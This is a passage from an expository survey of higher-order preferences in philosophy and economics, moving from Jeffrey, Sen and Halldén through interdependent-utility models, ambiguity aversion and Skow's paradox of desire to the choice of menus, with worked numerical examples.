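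The domain of Jeffrey's ranking is clear as long as one is careful about negation. If it is false that she prefers smoking, it doesn't follow that she prefers abstaining, since she may be indifferent. The notation can also express the preferences of a man who wanted a Porsche, wished he didn't, and then decided to get rid of the wish. If Q is the sentence that reports his wish, his final preference is "not-Q pref Q".

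Bolker proved a representation theorem for preferences among propositions, but it requires a richer domain than the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem. Any proposition the agent cares about must be endlessly divisible into more specific ones, so three situations are too few. The representation is also usually less unique, because several combinations of probabilities and desirabilities can represent the same ranking and differ by more than a choice of zero and unit.

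The weak point is that preferences about preferences can be hard to observe. Jeffrey thought that choice should reveal preference at least to the extent that an agent chooses one of the highest-ranked of what she takes to be her options. A smoker who believes that she is stuck with her craving doesn't regard "I prefer abstaining" as an option. She may rank it above everything else in her life, and on Jeffrey's condition none of her choices has to show it.

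### Sen's ranking of orderings

Sen came to the subject by criticizing his fellow economists. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he complained that they give a person a single preference ordering and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, sum up her idea of what should be done and describe what she chooses, all at once. In the passage that *Sen on Economic Rationality* (2006) reproduces, he grants that such a person may be rational in the limited sense of choosing consistently, but says that someone with no use for distinctions between such different concepts must be "a bit of a fool".

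The ordering that describes a person's choices can differ from the one that describes her enjoyment. For example, a woman spends her Saturday delivering leaflets for a political party, although she would have enjoyed staying at home more and doesn't expect her leaflets to change the election result. Delivering leaflets ranks first in the ordering that describes her choices, but staying at home ranks first in the one that describes her enjoyment. Sen proposed ranking the orderings themselves, and he called the result a meta-ranking. He treated a morality as a meta-ranking that ranks the possible orderings of outcomes from more to less moral, so it covers second-best orderings as well as the ideal one.

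He had worked out the idea in *Choice, Orderings, and Morality* (1974) with the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two people each decide whether to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. In MacIntosh's version, from *Co-operative Solutions to the Prisoner's Dilemma*, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 4 and the other gets 1. Whatever the other player does, defecting gives a player the higher payoff (4 instead of 3, or 2 instead of 1). So two players who each want the highest payoff for themselves both defect, and they get 2 each when they could have had 3.

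Sen compared the players' actual ordering with two others they might have had. A player with assurance preferences wants to cooperate if the other does, but not otherwise. A player with other-regarding preferences wants to cooperate in either case. The table shows one possible version of each ordering for a woman playing against a man, with 4 for her highest-ranked outcome and 1 for her lowest.

| Outcome | Actual ordering | Assurance | Other-regarding |
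|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| She defects, he cooperates | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Both defect | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| She cooperates, he defects | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If both players act as if they had other-regarding preferences, both cooperate, and each gets 3 according to their actual preferences. Assurance preferences lead to the same outcome if each player trusts the other to cooperate. So both players satisfy their actual preferences better by acting as if they had different ones.

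Self-interest alone is not enough to make a player want other-regarding preferences. Suppose each player could decide in private which ordering to act on. If she switches to the other-regarding ordering and he keeps his actual one, she gets 1 and he gets 4. If both switch they get 3 each, and if neither does they get 2 each. These are the payoffs of the original game, so each player does best by not switching, and the choice of ordering is itself a prisoner's dilemma. Assurance preferences are safer if the players can tell what each other's preferences are, because an assurance player who sees that she is facing a defector will defect too and lose nothing. She lacks this protection if preferences are private.

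For this reason the ranking of orderings has to rest on something other than each player's own payoff, and Sen made it a moral ranking. It might put the other-regarding ordering first, assurance next and the players' actual ordering last. A player who accepts this ranking has a reason to act on one of the higher orderings. But she would then be acting against her actual preferences, which is irrational by the usual economic definition, even when both players end up better off. Sen could answer that this counts against the definition, which allows each person only one ordering. That answer is fair, but it doesn't settle how much weight the player should give the moral ranking when the other player may defect and leave her with a payoff of 1.

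Sen's model has a clearly stated domain, the possible orderings of the outcomes. Four outcomes have 75 orderings, counting ties. Hardly any moral view would rank every pair of these orderings, so the meta-ranking will usually be incomplete, and then no utility function in the strict sense can represent it. This defect is smaller than it sounds, because to guide the players morally, the ranking only needs to compare the few orderings they might realistically act on.

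Ji makes the more basic complaint that Sen technically described a first-order preference over real numbers, with higher numbers standing for more moral outcomes. On this reading, the agent wants more morality as she might want more money, and she cares about orderings only because each comes with a quantity of morality.

The complaint fits one version of the model. If an agent cares only about how moral an ordering is, her preference is for morality. She should be equally content with any two orderings that have the same score, and perhaps with anything else that has that score, such as a donation. But the complaint doesn't follow from the use of numbers alone, because every utility function over orderings assigns numbers to them. If the numbers only record how she ranks the orderings, she is ranking preferences, and her ranking is second-order by the definition used since the start. Sen's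 own account, in which the items ranked are orderings of outcomes, seems closer to this.

It is less clear that a moral meta-ranking is a preference. The woman in the game may believe that other-regarding preferences are morally best and still not want to acquire them or act on them. Her meta-ranking would then be a belief about morality. Watson would have accepted this, since he thought authority comes from judgements about what is worthwhile. But a theorist who wants to represent the meta-ranking as part of the woman's utility must also assume that she cares about being moral, and Sen's apparatus does not specify how much she cares.

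### Hirschman and the problem of evidence

A few years later, the economist Albert Hirschman took up the ranking of preferences. In *Against Parsimony* (1984), he argued that economics described even consumption and production too simply, and that preferences about preferences, which he called metapreferences, would improve the description. He used them to distinguish changes of taste from changes of value. A shopper who drifts from apples to pears has changed her taste, and she doesn't need a reason. A woman who gives up meat after months of arguing with her friends and herself has changed her values, because she has come to reject a preference she used to have. Hirschman took argument about a preference as a sign that it is a value.

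He thought economists treated every preference as a taste, and that this affected their advice. If a factory pollutes a river, an economist will tend to recommend a charge on pollution, which makes polluting more expensive but leaves the owners' preferences unchanged. A legal ban also raises the cost, but it marks polluting as wrong too, and over time it may lead owners to want to be the sort who don't pollute. Whether laws often have that effect is an empirical matter, but someone who recognises only first-order preferences has no reason to look for it.

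Hirschman also saw how difficult it would be to show that metapreferences exist. If a woman's preferences always agree with her metapreferences, an observer can explain everything she does without mentioning the metapreferences. If a man says every day for forty years that he would like to prefer not to smoke, and smokes every day, his metapreference has no effect on what he does, and people will eventually doubt that he has it. Hirschman concluded that the convincing evidence lies in changes of behaviour. If the smoker struggles, quits, relapses and quits again, his wish to be different helps to explain the pattern.

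That is sensible, but the smoker may still have quit only to protect her lungs. An observer would need to know whether she struggled before she had any new information about her health. A lifelong failure does not necessarily show that the wish was never there, either. Frankfurt's unwilling addict always gives in to his craving, but his misery is some evidence that he wishes he didn't.

Ji thinks such doubts arose partly because earlier writers studied a single fixed choice, such as Jeffrey's smoker deciding whether to smoke. Others have tried to change how preferences are inferred from choices. In *Revealed Meta-Preferences* (2011), Silva-Leander set out to formalise Sen's criticism of the assumption that people consistently maximise utility, and explored alternative versions of the axiom that connects choices to preferences.

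### Halldén's axiom

Halldén's model comes closest to being measurable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy places him among the early founders of the logic of preference for his 1957 work. In *The Foundations of Decision Logic* (1980), he asked when it is better to have one preference than another and answered with a rule about coin tosses.

Suppose an agent likes x1 at least as much as y1, and x2 at least as much as y2. Halldén's axiom is that she prefers preferring x1 to y1 over preferring x2 to y2 exactly when she likes a fair coin toss between x1 and y2 at least as much as one between x2 and y1. Each toss combines the better option from one pair with the worse option from the other.

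The reason for this arrangement appears when we write u for the agent's utility function. The condition on the coin tosses is:

½u(x1) + ½u(y2) ≥ ½u(x2) + ½u(y1)

Multiplying by two and rearranging gives:

u(x1) − u(y1) ≥ u(x2) − u(y2)

The axiom ranks preferences by their strength, so the wider the gap in utility between two options, the more valuable it is to prefer the better one.

Halldén supported this with a thought experiment, which Ji retells. A man likes orange juice best, then grape juice, then water, and petrol least. He is about to have brain surgery that will leave him indifferent either between water and petrol or between the two juices, and the surgeon asks which preference he wants to keep. Suppose his utilities are 10 for orange juice, 9 for grape juice, 8 for water and −100 for petrol. The gap between water and petrol is 108, and the gap between the juices is 1. A coin toss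 between water and grape juice is worth 8.5 to him, while a toss between orange juice and petrol is worth −45. Under the axiom, he should therefore keep the preference for water over petrol, which is also the sensible choice. Doubling the utilities and adding ten, as with the ice cream, wouldn't change the answer.

The philosopher Frank Ramsey had used coin tosses in this way in 1926 to measure how much more a person wants one thing than another. He started with an event that the person doesn't care about for its own sake, such as how a coin lands. If one side of the coin wins the better of two prizes and the other side wins the worse, and the person doesn't mind which is which, he must regard heads and tails as equally likely. Ramsey could then compare differences in value. Suppose the person is indifferent between a toss that gives him a on heads and d on tails, and one that gives him b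 on heads and c on tails. Then a and d are together worth as much as b and c, so the step from b up to a is as large as the step from d up to c. Halldén adopted this method and interpreted a ranking of such steps as a ranking of the person's preferences.

The interpretation needs more support than the arithmetic. In the surgery case, the patient wants to keep a preference because of what he would drink without it. Suppose that after the operation he picks at random between drinks he can't rank. When he chooses between water and petrol, his expected utility falls from 8 to −46, a loss of 54. When he chooses between the juices, it falls from 10 to 9.5, a loss of 0.5. The first loss is 108 times the second, which matches the ratio of the gaps. But the calculation assumes that he will face each pair equally often. If he faces the choice with petrol less than once for every 108 choices between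 juices, he would lose more by giving up the preference between juices. The axiom leaves out how often a preference will be useful. It also assumes a particular way of choosing when indifferent, although, as Ji points out, someone who is indifferent might take either drink.

Ji's other criticism is more damaging for a theory of higher-order preference. Halldén's rule ranks only preferences that the agent already has, and so treats them as ideal. It can compare a smoker's preference for smoking over abstaining with her preference for tea over coffee, but not with a preference for abstaining over smoking, which she lacks. If we extended the formula to cover that case, and smoking had utility 6 for her and abstaining 2, then preferring smoking would score 4 and preferring abstaining −4. Reversing a preference always reverses the sign of the gap, so nobody could ever prefer to have the opposite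 of a preference they had. That would rule out the smoker who would rather prefer abstaining, the case that makes the subject interesting to most people. Ji later generalised the axiom to larger menus and to preferences that the agent regards as ideal but may not have.

The model does well on the tests within its limits. Its domain consists of the agent's own preferences between pairs of options. The ordering is complete and transitive because it follows the size of ordinary numbers. Those numbers exist whenever her preferences among lotteries obey the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. A researcher can also observe her choices between coin tosses, but those choices directly reveal only her first-order utilities. To infer which preferences she would rather have, the researcher must already accept Halldén's axiom.

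### Sahlin's experiment

One way to check the axiom is to compare people's direct answers about their preferences with their judgements about coin tosses, as Sahlin (1981) did in *Preference among preferences as a method for obtaining a higher ordered metric scale*. He wanted a practical way to build a scale that ranks items and also ranks all the distances in value between them, including distances made up of smaller ones. For the four drinks, such a scale would show that water is much further from petrol than orange juice is from water, without assigning the numbers 108 and 2 to those distances.

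The established method was to have people compare 50–50 gambles, as in Ramsey's procedure. Sahlin instead collected what he called secondary preferences, or preferences among preferences. In his first study, he examined whether the two methods put the distances in the same order. In the second, he derived a complete scale of this kind from data. According to Ji, Sahlin's work supported the link between second-order preferences and comparisons of 50–50 gambles.

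This result is useful because it suggests that people find questions about their preferences meaningful and don't answer them more or less at random. It is weaker evidence that they have a separate attitude towards their preferences. A participant who ranks his preference for water over petrol above his preference for one juice over another may only mean that petrol is far worse than water, while the juices are much alike. Both methods would then be measuring his first-order utilities, so their results should agree.

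A harder test of the axiom would use people who dislike one of their own strong preferences. On Halldén's rule, the more a smoker prefers smoking to abstaining, the more highly she should rank having that preference. Many heavy smokers who are trying to quit would presumably say that the stronger the preference is, the less they want to have it.

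## Utility functions that take utility as input, 1978 to 2020

Halldén started from an agent's utilities and worked out which of her preferences were worth keeping. Meanwhile, economists were using utilities as inputs to other utility functions. In these functions, a woman's utility may depend on her partner's, or her evaluation of a bet may depend on several expected utilities, one for each guess about the odds. Philosophers encountered a similar construction when they considered a man who wants his own life to go badly. These are the most literal cases of "a utility function about utility", but a function that takes utilities as input can still rank ordinary things, such as bets.

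### Two people who care about each other

Suppose Alice and Bob are fond of each other. Alice's utility is what she gets from her own life plus some fraction of Bob's utility, and his is what he gets from his own life plus some fraction of hers:

U_A = x_A + aU_B

U_B = x_B + bU_A

Here x_A and x_B stand for each person's own good, and a and b for how much each cares about the other. The equations are circular, since Alice's utility depends on Bob's, which depends on hers. But substituting the second equation into the first gives an ordinary formula:

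U_A = (x_A + a·x_B) ÷ (1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.5, Alice's own good is 10, and Bob's is 4, then Alice's utility is 12 ÷ 0.75, or 16. The matching formula for Bob gives 9 ÷ 0.75, or 12. The pair is a fixed point of the equations, meaning that substituting these utilities into the right-hand sides gives the same values back, since 10 plus half of 12 is 16, and 4 plus half of 16 is 12.

We can also reach the answer in steps. *Games of Love and Hate* (Ray and Vohra, 2020) describes a proposal that the economist Paul Samuelson made in 1981. A person's "first-order" utility function depends only on her own consumption. Her "second-order" function depends on everyone's first-order utility. Her "third-order" function depends on her own consumption and other people's second-order utility, and so on. For Alice and Bob, the sequence is:

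| Samuelson's order | Alice | Bob |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | 4 |
| Second | 12 | 9 |
| Third | 14.5 | 10 |
| Fourth | 15 | 11.25 |
| Fifth | 15.625 | 11.5 |
| Limit | 16 | 12 |

Samuelson's "second-order" has little to do with second-order preferences. In the second row, Alice is glad that Bob has a good life, but she isn't ranking anyone's preferences. Samuelson didn't pursue the sequence to its limit, reasoning that if it converges, each person's final utility will be a function of the first-order utilities anyway.

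### When the equations break down

The formula divides by 1 − ab, so it fails when ab equals 1. If Alice and Bob each give the other's utility full weight, her utility is 10 plus his and his is 4 plus hers. Her utility would then have to be 14 more than itself, which is impossible. (If their own goods happened to cancel out, at 10 and −10 for example, there would be infinitely many solutions instead.)

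Above that point the equations have a solution again, but an absurd one. If a and b are both 2, Alice's utility is −6 and Bob's is −8. These numbers satisfy both equations. In Alice's, for example, 10 plus twice −8 is −6. But if Alice's own good rises from 10 to 13, her utility falls from −6 to −7, although her equation is meant to describe someone who likes her own good and likes Bob to be happy.

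Ray and Vohra quote the economist David Pearce's diagnosis from 1983. Suppose Alice loses one unit of her own good. Her utility drops by 1, so Bob's drops by 2, so hers drops by another 4, and the "downward spiral" never stops. The equations still have a solution, but Alice and Bob would never reach it by reacting to each other. With weights of 0.5, the same loss lowers Alice's utility by 1, then 0.25, then 0.0625, and so on, for a total of 1⅓.

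With more than two people, the weights can be too large even when the product for every pair is below 1. Suppose three friends each put a weight of 0.6 on the utility of each of the others. The product for any two of them is only 0.36, but each friend's weights on the other two add up to 1.2. If everyone's own good is 1, the only solution gives each friend a utility of −5. With weights of 0.4, each friend's utility is 5.

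Kimball's *Making sense of two-sided altruism* (1987) formulated a theory for cases in which people care about each other, and Bergstrom's *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (1999) extended it with the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. For equations like Alice and Bob's, with any number of people and no negative weights, the condition is that units can be chosen for each person's utility so that each person's weights on the others add up to less than 1. For two people, this means that ab must be less than 1.

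Bergstrom showed that the theory extends to an endless list of people, which matters for families because one generation can follow another indefinitely. Suppose every generation puts a weight of 0.3 on its parents' utility and 0.3 on its children's. The weights add up to 0.6, which is less than 1, so each round of effects between generations is smaller than the last and the total is finite. If every generation's own good is 1, every generation's utility is 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5.

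### Units and what Alice ranks

The condition mentions units because a weight is meaningless without them. Alice's weight of 0.5 means that her utility rises by 0.5 when Bob's rises by one unit. A theorist may double all of Bob's utility numbers without changing his preferences, but if Alice's weight stays at 0.5, she now cares about him twice as much. To describe the same two people, the theorist must also halve Alice's weight to 0.25 and double Bob's weight on her to 1. The product ab is 0.25 either way, so the units don't affect whether the equations have a sensible solution.

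So each person's utility needs a fixed scale before anyone can write the equations. Bergstrom worked out which changes to a set of interdependent utility functions preserve everyone's preferences over allocations, where an allocation is a list of what each person gets. One unit of Alice's utility doesn't have to be the same amount of happiness as one unit of Bob's. The units need to match only if we want to read a weight of 1 as "she loves him as much as herself".

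The solution also reveals what Alice is ranking. Dividing by 0.75 doesn't alter the order of anything, so she ranks allocations by x_A + 0.5x_B. A woman who put a weight of 0.5 on Bob's own good and didn't care about his utility as such would rank them in the same way. *Altruism and Markets* calls people "naive" altruists if they value what others consume and "sophisticated" altruists if they value others' utility, and it shows that a model of naive altruism can represent both without loss of generality. (If ab is greater than 1, the divisor is negative and turns Alice's whole ranking upside down, which is why more of her own good seems to make her worse off.)

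Alice's utility function therefore ranks allocations, not preferences, even though Bob's utility is one of its inputs. An observer could learn whether she cares about his utility by waiting for his tastes to change. If Bob loses interest in football and comes to love opera, Alice will start buying him opera tickets if she cares about his utility, but not if she only values his going to football.

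The same function also easily produces a second-order preference. Suppose Bob could come to enjoy cheap wine as much as he now enjoys expensive wine. He would have more to spend on other things, so Alice would prefer him to have the cheaper taste. As in Jeffrey's model, though, this preference follows from values she already had.

One way to fix the scale is to measure each person's own good in dollars. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom 2004) gives an example in which Alice and Bob can rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month, with a study that only Alice would use and a lounge that only Bob would use. Each would pay $100 for their own room and, out of affection, $50 for the other to have theirs. On the dollar scale, each puts a weight of 0.5 on the other's good, because $50 is half of the $100 that the other would pay.

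No way of splitting the $250 rent is acceptable to both, even though the amounts they would pay add up to $300. If they split it equally, each pays $125 for a room worth $100 and loses $25. Alice also minds Bob's loss, so the flat is worth −$37.50 to her. Each would accept the flat only if he or she paid $50 or less. The $300 includes Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge but leaves out her regret at what he pays for it.

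### Love, hate and the Prisoner's Dilemma

Ray and Vohra dropped the assumption that the equations are linear and let people hate as well as love each other. In their general model, a person's utility depends on her own action and on other people's utilities. Other people's actions affect her only through their effect on those people's utilities. With these changes, the equations can have more than one solution. For example, if each of two lovers has a utility equal to the square root of the other's, both utilities can be 0 or both can be 1.

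To rule this out, Ray and Vohra assume that every combination of actions leads to exactly one set of utilities and that very large utilities don't keep increasing each other without limit. They call these two conditions coherence and require them to hold even when some people's utilities are held constant. They also assume that each person's utility varies continuously with the others'.

Ray and Vohra prove from these assumptions that every Nash equilibrium of a "game of love and hate", their name for a game that meets the assumptions, is Pareto optimal. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of actions in which no player can gain by changing only her own action. It is Pareto optimal if no other combination would make someone better off without making anyone worse off. The result is surprising because in general an equilibrium may be bad for everyone, as when both players defect in the Prisoner's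 Dilemma. The theorem holds whether the players love each other, hate each other or do some of both.

Part of the explanation is that Alice's actions affect Bob's utility only through her own. In equilibrium she is already doing as well as she can, so a small change in her actions barely affects her utility, and therefore barely affects Bob's. Ray and Vohra offer this only as intuition, because it covers small changes in smooth functions and their proof is more general.

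The theorem requires coherence. Ray and Vohra illustrate why with Hatfield and McCoy, who enjoy whiskey and detest each other. Each man's utility is the amount he drinks, up to one unit, minus twice the other man's utility. The only solution to these equations is that a man's utility equals two-thirds of what his enemy drinks minus one-third of what he drinks himself. So both men abstain and have a utility of 0, although each would have ⅓ if they both drank a full unit. This is Pearce's spiral with hatred in place of love, since both weights are −2 and their product is 4.

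The Prisoner's Dilemma has a bad equilibrium too, so it can't be a game of love and hate, but one can write it as though it were. With the payoffs from Sen's example, a defector's utility is 6 minus twice the other player's if the other player's is at most 3, and 3 otherwise. A cooperator's utility is 9 minus twice the other player's if the other player's is at most 4.5, and 4.5 otherwise. These rules reproduce all four outcomes. For example, if one player defects and the other cooperates, the only consistent utilities are 4 for the defector and 1 for the cooperator.

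But the defector's utility drops steadily to 0 as the other player's rises to 3, and then jumps to 3. Ordinary feelings about another person don't change that way. Ray and Vohra show that no continuous version of the rules can be coherent. They also prove that a continuous formula of this kind exists for a very wide class of games, including games whose players seem indifferent to each other's feelings. So even if someone's utility function can be written with another person's utility as an input, that is no evidence that she cares about that person's utility.

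### Uncertainty about the odds

A person's utilities can also be inputs to another of her own utility functions. Economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus developed an influential model of this kind in *Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty and Dynamic Choice Theory* (1978). They wanted to describe someone who cares about when she learns the result of a gamble, even if she can't act on the news.

Suppose a coin toss will determine whether a woman's utility next week is 20 or 80. In the standard theory, she is indifferent between a toss today and a toss next week. Kreps and Porteus let her rank lotteries that also specify when each uncertainty is resolved. They applied the independence axiom at each date but didn't assume this indifference to timing. Under their axioms, her utility today is the expected value of a function of next week's utility.

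If that function is the square root, a toss today leads to √20 or √80, which average about 6.7. A toss next week has an expected utility of 50 when the week begins, and √50 is about 7.1, so she would rather wait. If the function were the square, she would rather know now.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, applied a function to expected utilities for a different purpose, which was to describe people who dislike not knowing the odds. Economists call this ambiguity aversion. For example, an urn holds 100 balls, each red or black, and a woman thinks it equally likely that 20 or 80 of them are red. She can bet on red, with a utility of 100 if she wins and 0 if she loses. The bet has an expected utility of 20 if 20 balls are red, and 80 if 80 are red.

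Someone who maximises expected utility averages 20 and 80 and values the bet at 50. Klibanoff and colleagues apply an increasing function to 20 and to 80 before averaging. If the function is the square root, the average is (√20 + √80) ÷ 2, or about 6.71, which is the square root of 45. The bet is then as good as a sure utility of 45.

A bet on black is also worth 45 to her, by the same calculation. But a bet on either colour from an urn with exactly 50 red balls is worth 50, so she prefers the known urn whichever colour she bets on. Daniel Ellsberg made this pattern famous in 1961. No single estimate of the number of red balls can explain it. If she thought red was less likely than black in the unknown urn, that would explain her preference when betting on red, but she would then prefer the unknown urn when betting on black.

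The more sharply the function bends, the more the bad case counts. Expected utilities of 20 and 80 give these values:

| Function applied before averaging | Value of the bet |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| Square root | 45 |
| Logarithm | 40 |
| Minus one divided by the expected utility | 32 |
| Limit of ever greater ambiguity aversion | 20 |

In the last row she looks only at the worst odds she considers possible. Klibanoff and colleagues point out that this limiting case of their model is the rule Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989, which is to maximise the worst expected utility. Their model is easier to use than Gilboa and Schmeidler's rule for problems such as choosing a portfolio, because small changes in a bet never make her switch abruptly from one set of odds to another.

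Klibanoff and colleagues average utility over the draw from the urn, apply the function to that average, and then average the results over what the urn might contain. The mistake of squaring the ice-cream utilities was different because it applied a function before any averaging. When she knows the odds, there is only one possible urn, so she ranks gambles as she did before.

### Where the second function comes from

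Klibanoff and colleagues establish that the square root is part of the woman's preferences, and not just something the theorist added, by giving her two kinds of bet to rank. The calculation alone doesn't prove this. The first kind is an ordinary bet, such as one on the colour of the next ball. The second is a bet on the odds themselves, such as a ticket that pays if the urn holds 80 red balls.

They make three main assumptions about her preferences. First, when she knows the odds, she maximises expected utility, which gives her an ordinary utility function. Second, she also maximises expected utility when she bets on what the odds are, possibly with a different utility function, and these bets reveal how likely she thinks each urn is. Third, her rankings of the two kinds of bet must agree, so that a bet on red is exactly as good to her as a ticket that pays a sure prize with a utility of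 20 if the urn holds 20 red balls and one with a utility of 80 if it holds 80.

The square root then represents the difference between her two utility functions. If she would exchange that ticket for a sure utility of 45, she is more cautious when she bets on what the urn contains than when she bets on a coin. This "utility of expected utility" compactly represents two ordinary utility functions, one for each kind of risk, and her bets can reveal both. The function is legitimate, and economists call the result second-order expected utility, but "second-order" refers to uncertainty about probabilities. She may never have thought about which preferences she would like to have. If she wishes that unknown odds bothered her less, the model doesn't include that second-order preference.

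The bets on urns are essential for separating her beliefs about the urn from her attitude toward uncertainty about it. Klibanoff and colleagues regard this separation as a key feature of the model. Her value of 45 for the bet on red isn't enough on its own, because it could come from the square root and expected utilities of 20 and 80, or from the logarithm and expected utilities of about 28 and 72. In the second case, she would be less unsure about the urn but would mind the uncertainty more.

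The scale matters here too. Adding 10 to all of the woman's ordinary utilities doesn't change her preferences when she knows the odds. But if the theorist still takes square roots, the numbers become √30 and √90, and the bet is worth about 46 on the original scale. To describe the same woman, the theorist must subtract the 10 before taking square roots. The two functions represent her attitude to ambiguity only as a pair, just as Alice's weight represents her affection for Bob only together with his units.

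Paying out on the tickets is the hard part in practice. An experimenter can empty an urn and count the balls, but nobody can check whether the chance of a recession really was 30%. Denti and Pomatto (2022), in *Model and Predictive Uncertainty*, derived the same formula without the tickets, from preferences over acts that assign to each state of the world a lottery with known odds. Their main axiom weakens the independence conditions in earlier theories.

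They pay special attention to a person who believes that enough data would reveal the true probabilities. She might expect to learn what is in the urn by drawing and replacing a ball thousands of times. This belief is natural for urns and perhaps for car accidents, but much less so for a one-off event such as a particular war, where it is unclear what it would mean for there to be several possible "true" probabilities.

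### The man who wants to be badly off

Alice's utility depends on itself through Bob's, but on some theories of welfare a person can create such a loop alone. *Preferentism and the Paradox of Desire* (Skow 2009) defends a version of preferentism on which a person's life goes well to the extent that he gets what he wants for its own sake. His welfare at a given moment is the total intensity of his satisfied desires minus the total intensity of his frustrated ones.

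Suppose a man wants a cold beer, salty peanuts and warm weather, and is mostly going without, so these desires contribute −6 to his welfare. Out of self-loathing, he also wants to be badly off, meaning that his welfare is below zero, and this desire has an intensity of 10. There is a contradiction whether this desire is satisfied or frustrated. If it is satisfied, his welfare is −6 + 10, or 4, so he isn't badly off and the desire isn't satisfied. If it is frustrated, his welfare is −6 − 10, or −16, so he is badly off and the desire is satisfied.

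If such a man is possible and preferentism implies that he isn't, then preferentism is false. Skow traces this argument in print to a 2004 book by Fred Feldman. Chris Heathwood discussed it in 2005 and Ben Bradley in 2007.

A preferentist could deny that anyone can want to be badly off. On one account, to want something is to be disposed to bring about certain possible worlds, and for this desire there is no consistent way to say which worlds those are. On this view, a man who thinks he has the desire must want something else, such as to have none of his ordinary desires satisfied. Bradley objected that this reply relies on preferentism, the theory under attack, to decide what people can want. Hedonists, who identify welfare with pleasure, see nothing incoherent in wanting to be badly off.

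Skow gives two further reasons to resist the denial. Suppose a man wants peanuts with an intensity of 20, is eating some, and wants to be badly off with an intensity of 10. His welfare is 10 and there is no contradiction. But as he eats, his desire for peanuts weakens, and once it falls below 10 the contradiction returns. He would then have to stop wanting to be badly off, even if all he noticed was that he was less keen on peanuts.

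The other reason involves two people. If Alice's only desire is that Bob be well off, and Bob's only desire is that Alice be badly off, the theory again has no consistent answer. If Bob is well off, Alice has what she wants and is well off, so Bob is badly off. If Bob is badly off, Alice is badly off too, so Bob has what he wants and is well off. Both desires are ordinary, and it is hard to believe that two people couldn't have them at once.

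### Skow's degrees of satisfaction

Skow's solution is to let desires be partly satisfied. He measures satisfaction from −1, for complete frustration, to 1, for complete satisfaction, and multiplies it by the intensity of the desire. In his simplest version, a person's welfare can't go above some maximum M or below −M, and the worse off the man is, the better satisfied is his desire to be badly off. The degree of satisfaction is −W ÷ M, where W is his welfare. So his welfare must solve this equation:

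W = −6 + 10 × (−W ÷ M)

The solution is W = −6M ÷ (M + 10). If M is 20, his welfare is −4, which satisfies his desire to be badly off to degree 0.2. That adds 2 to the −6 from his other desires and gives −4 again, so he is still badly off even though this desire is partly satisfied.

To see why this works, we can treat the theory as a procedure that takes a guess about the man's welfare, works out how far his desires are satisfied, and returns the resulting welfare. A guess is consistent if it is a fixed point, meaning that the procedure returns the same number. In the yes-or-no version, every negative guess returns 4 and every other guess returns −16. There is no fixed point because the output jumps from above the guess to below it at zero. In the graded version, the output falls continuously from 4 to −16 as the guess rises. It starts above the guess and ends below it, so the two must be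 equal at some point. Decision theorists look for such fixed points when they have to apply a criterion for choosing to itself.

The argument requires only continuity, so Skow does not need the straight line or the limits on welfare. Satisfaction might instead fall from 1 to −1 as welfare rises from −0.1 to 0.1. There is still a fixed point, but the man's welfare is now about −0.06 instead of −4, although his desires and their intensities are the same.

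The weakest part of Skow's solution is that the man's welfare depends on exactly how the satisfaction of one desire varies with his welfare, and Skow offers no general theory of how it varies. He asks, for example, how satisfied a runner's desire to finish a marathon in three hours is if she finishes in 3:01, and he doubts that people can find the answer by introspection.

The steep version also lacks the convergence that made 16 and 12 believable for Alice and Bob. With M at 20, starting from −6 and feeding each result back in gives −3, −4.5, −3.75 and so on, approaching −4. With the narrow band, the same procedure swings between 4 and −16 forever. Skow can fairly reply that a theory of welfare needs only a consistent answer, not a way to reach it, but Pearce rejected solutions to the equations of mutual love because there was no such way to reach them.

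Skow admits that his theory still rules out a "sharp cut-off" desire to be badly off, one that is fully satisfied at any welfare below zero and not satisfied at all otherwise. He doubts that anyone has good reason to think such desires exist. For those who insist that satisfaction is always yes-or-no, he suggests letting a person's welfare depend on how close their desires come to being satisfied, which also restores the continuity.

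A man whose only desire is to be well off has the opposite problem. In the yes-or-no version, he is well off if he is well off and badly off if he isn't, so either outcome is consistent. His case is like that of the lovers who may both be at 0 or both at 1. Skow leaves open whether there is any fact about how well his life is going.

None of this is a problem for utility functions in the strict sense. To calculate welfare, preferentists need intensities on a common scale and a zero that separates a good life from a bad one, and the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms don't provide that zero. The paradoxical desire also can't arise under these axioms, because an agent's utilities represent her preferences, so she can't prefer an outcome with lower utility. If a self-loathing man ranks his miserable futures above his pleasant ones, the miserable ones have the higher utility. He can want less pleasure,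 health or welfare without contradiction, as long as the theorist doesn't define his welfare by what he wants.

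## Reading higher-order preferences from choices of menus, 1979 to 2018

A smoker can say that she wishes she preferred abstaining, but many economists trust choices more than self-reports. From 1979, some of them looked for evidence of such wishes in choices of menus, where a person picks a menu now and an option from it later. For example, a woman might choose a restaurant in the morning and a meal at lunchtime. Her choice of restaurant may show what she expects to want at lunchtime, and perhaps also what she thinks of wanting it.

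A diner who knows her tastes and isn't tempted by anything can judge each restaurant by its best dish. If she likes the Italian restaurant at least as much as the Greek one, she should be indifferent between the Italian restaurant and one that serves both menus, since the best dish is the same. An observer learns something new if the diner strictly prefers either the longer or the shorter menu.

### Keeping options open

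In 1979, a year after his work with Porteus on the timing of news, David Kreps studied people who prefer longer menus. His explanation was that they are unsure what they will want. Suppose a woman books a table a week ahead and may feel like fish or steak that day. In a fish mood, fish is worth 10 to her and steak is worth 4, and in a steak mood the values are reversed. If she thinks the moods equally likely, a restaurant that serves only one dish is worth 7 to her, and one that serves both is worth 10 because she can order whichever she prefers when she arrives.

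Her choice of the longer menu thus reveals that she is uncertain about her own future preferences. It doesn't reveal how likely she thinks each mood is, because halving a mood's probability and doubling how much it matters would leave the value of every menu unchanged.

A taste for flexibility isn't evidence of a second-order preference. Someone who wants to keep her options open has beliefs about her future preferences, but she needn't rank them. She wants to be able to satisfy whatever preference she turns out to have, and may not care which one it is.

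### The salad and the burger

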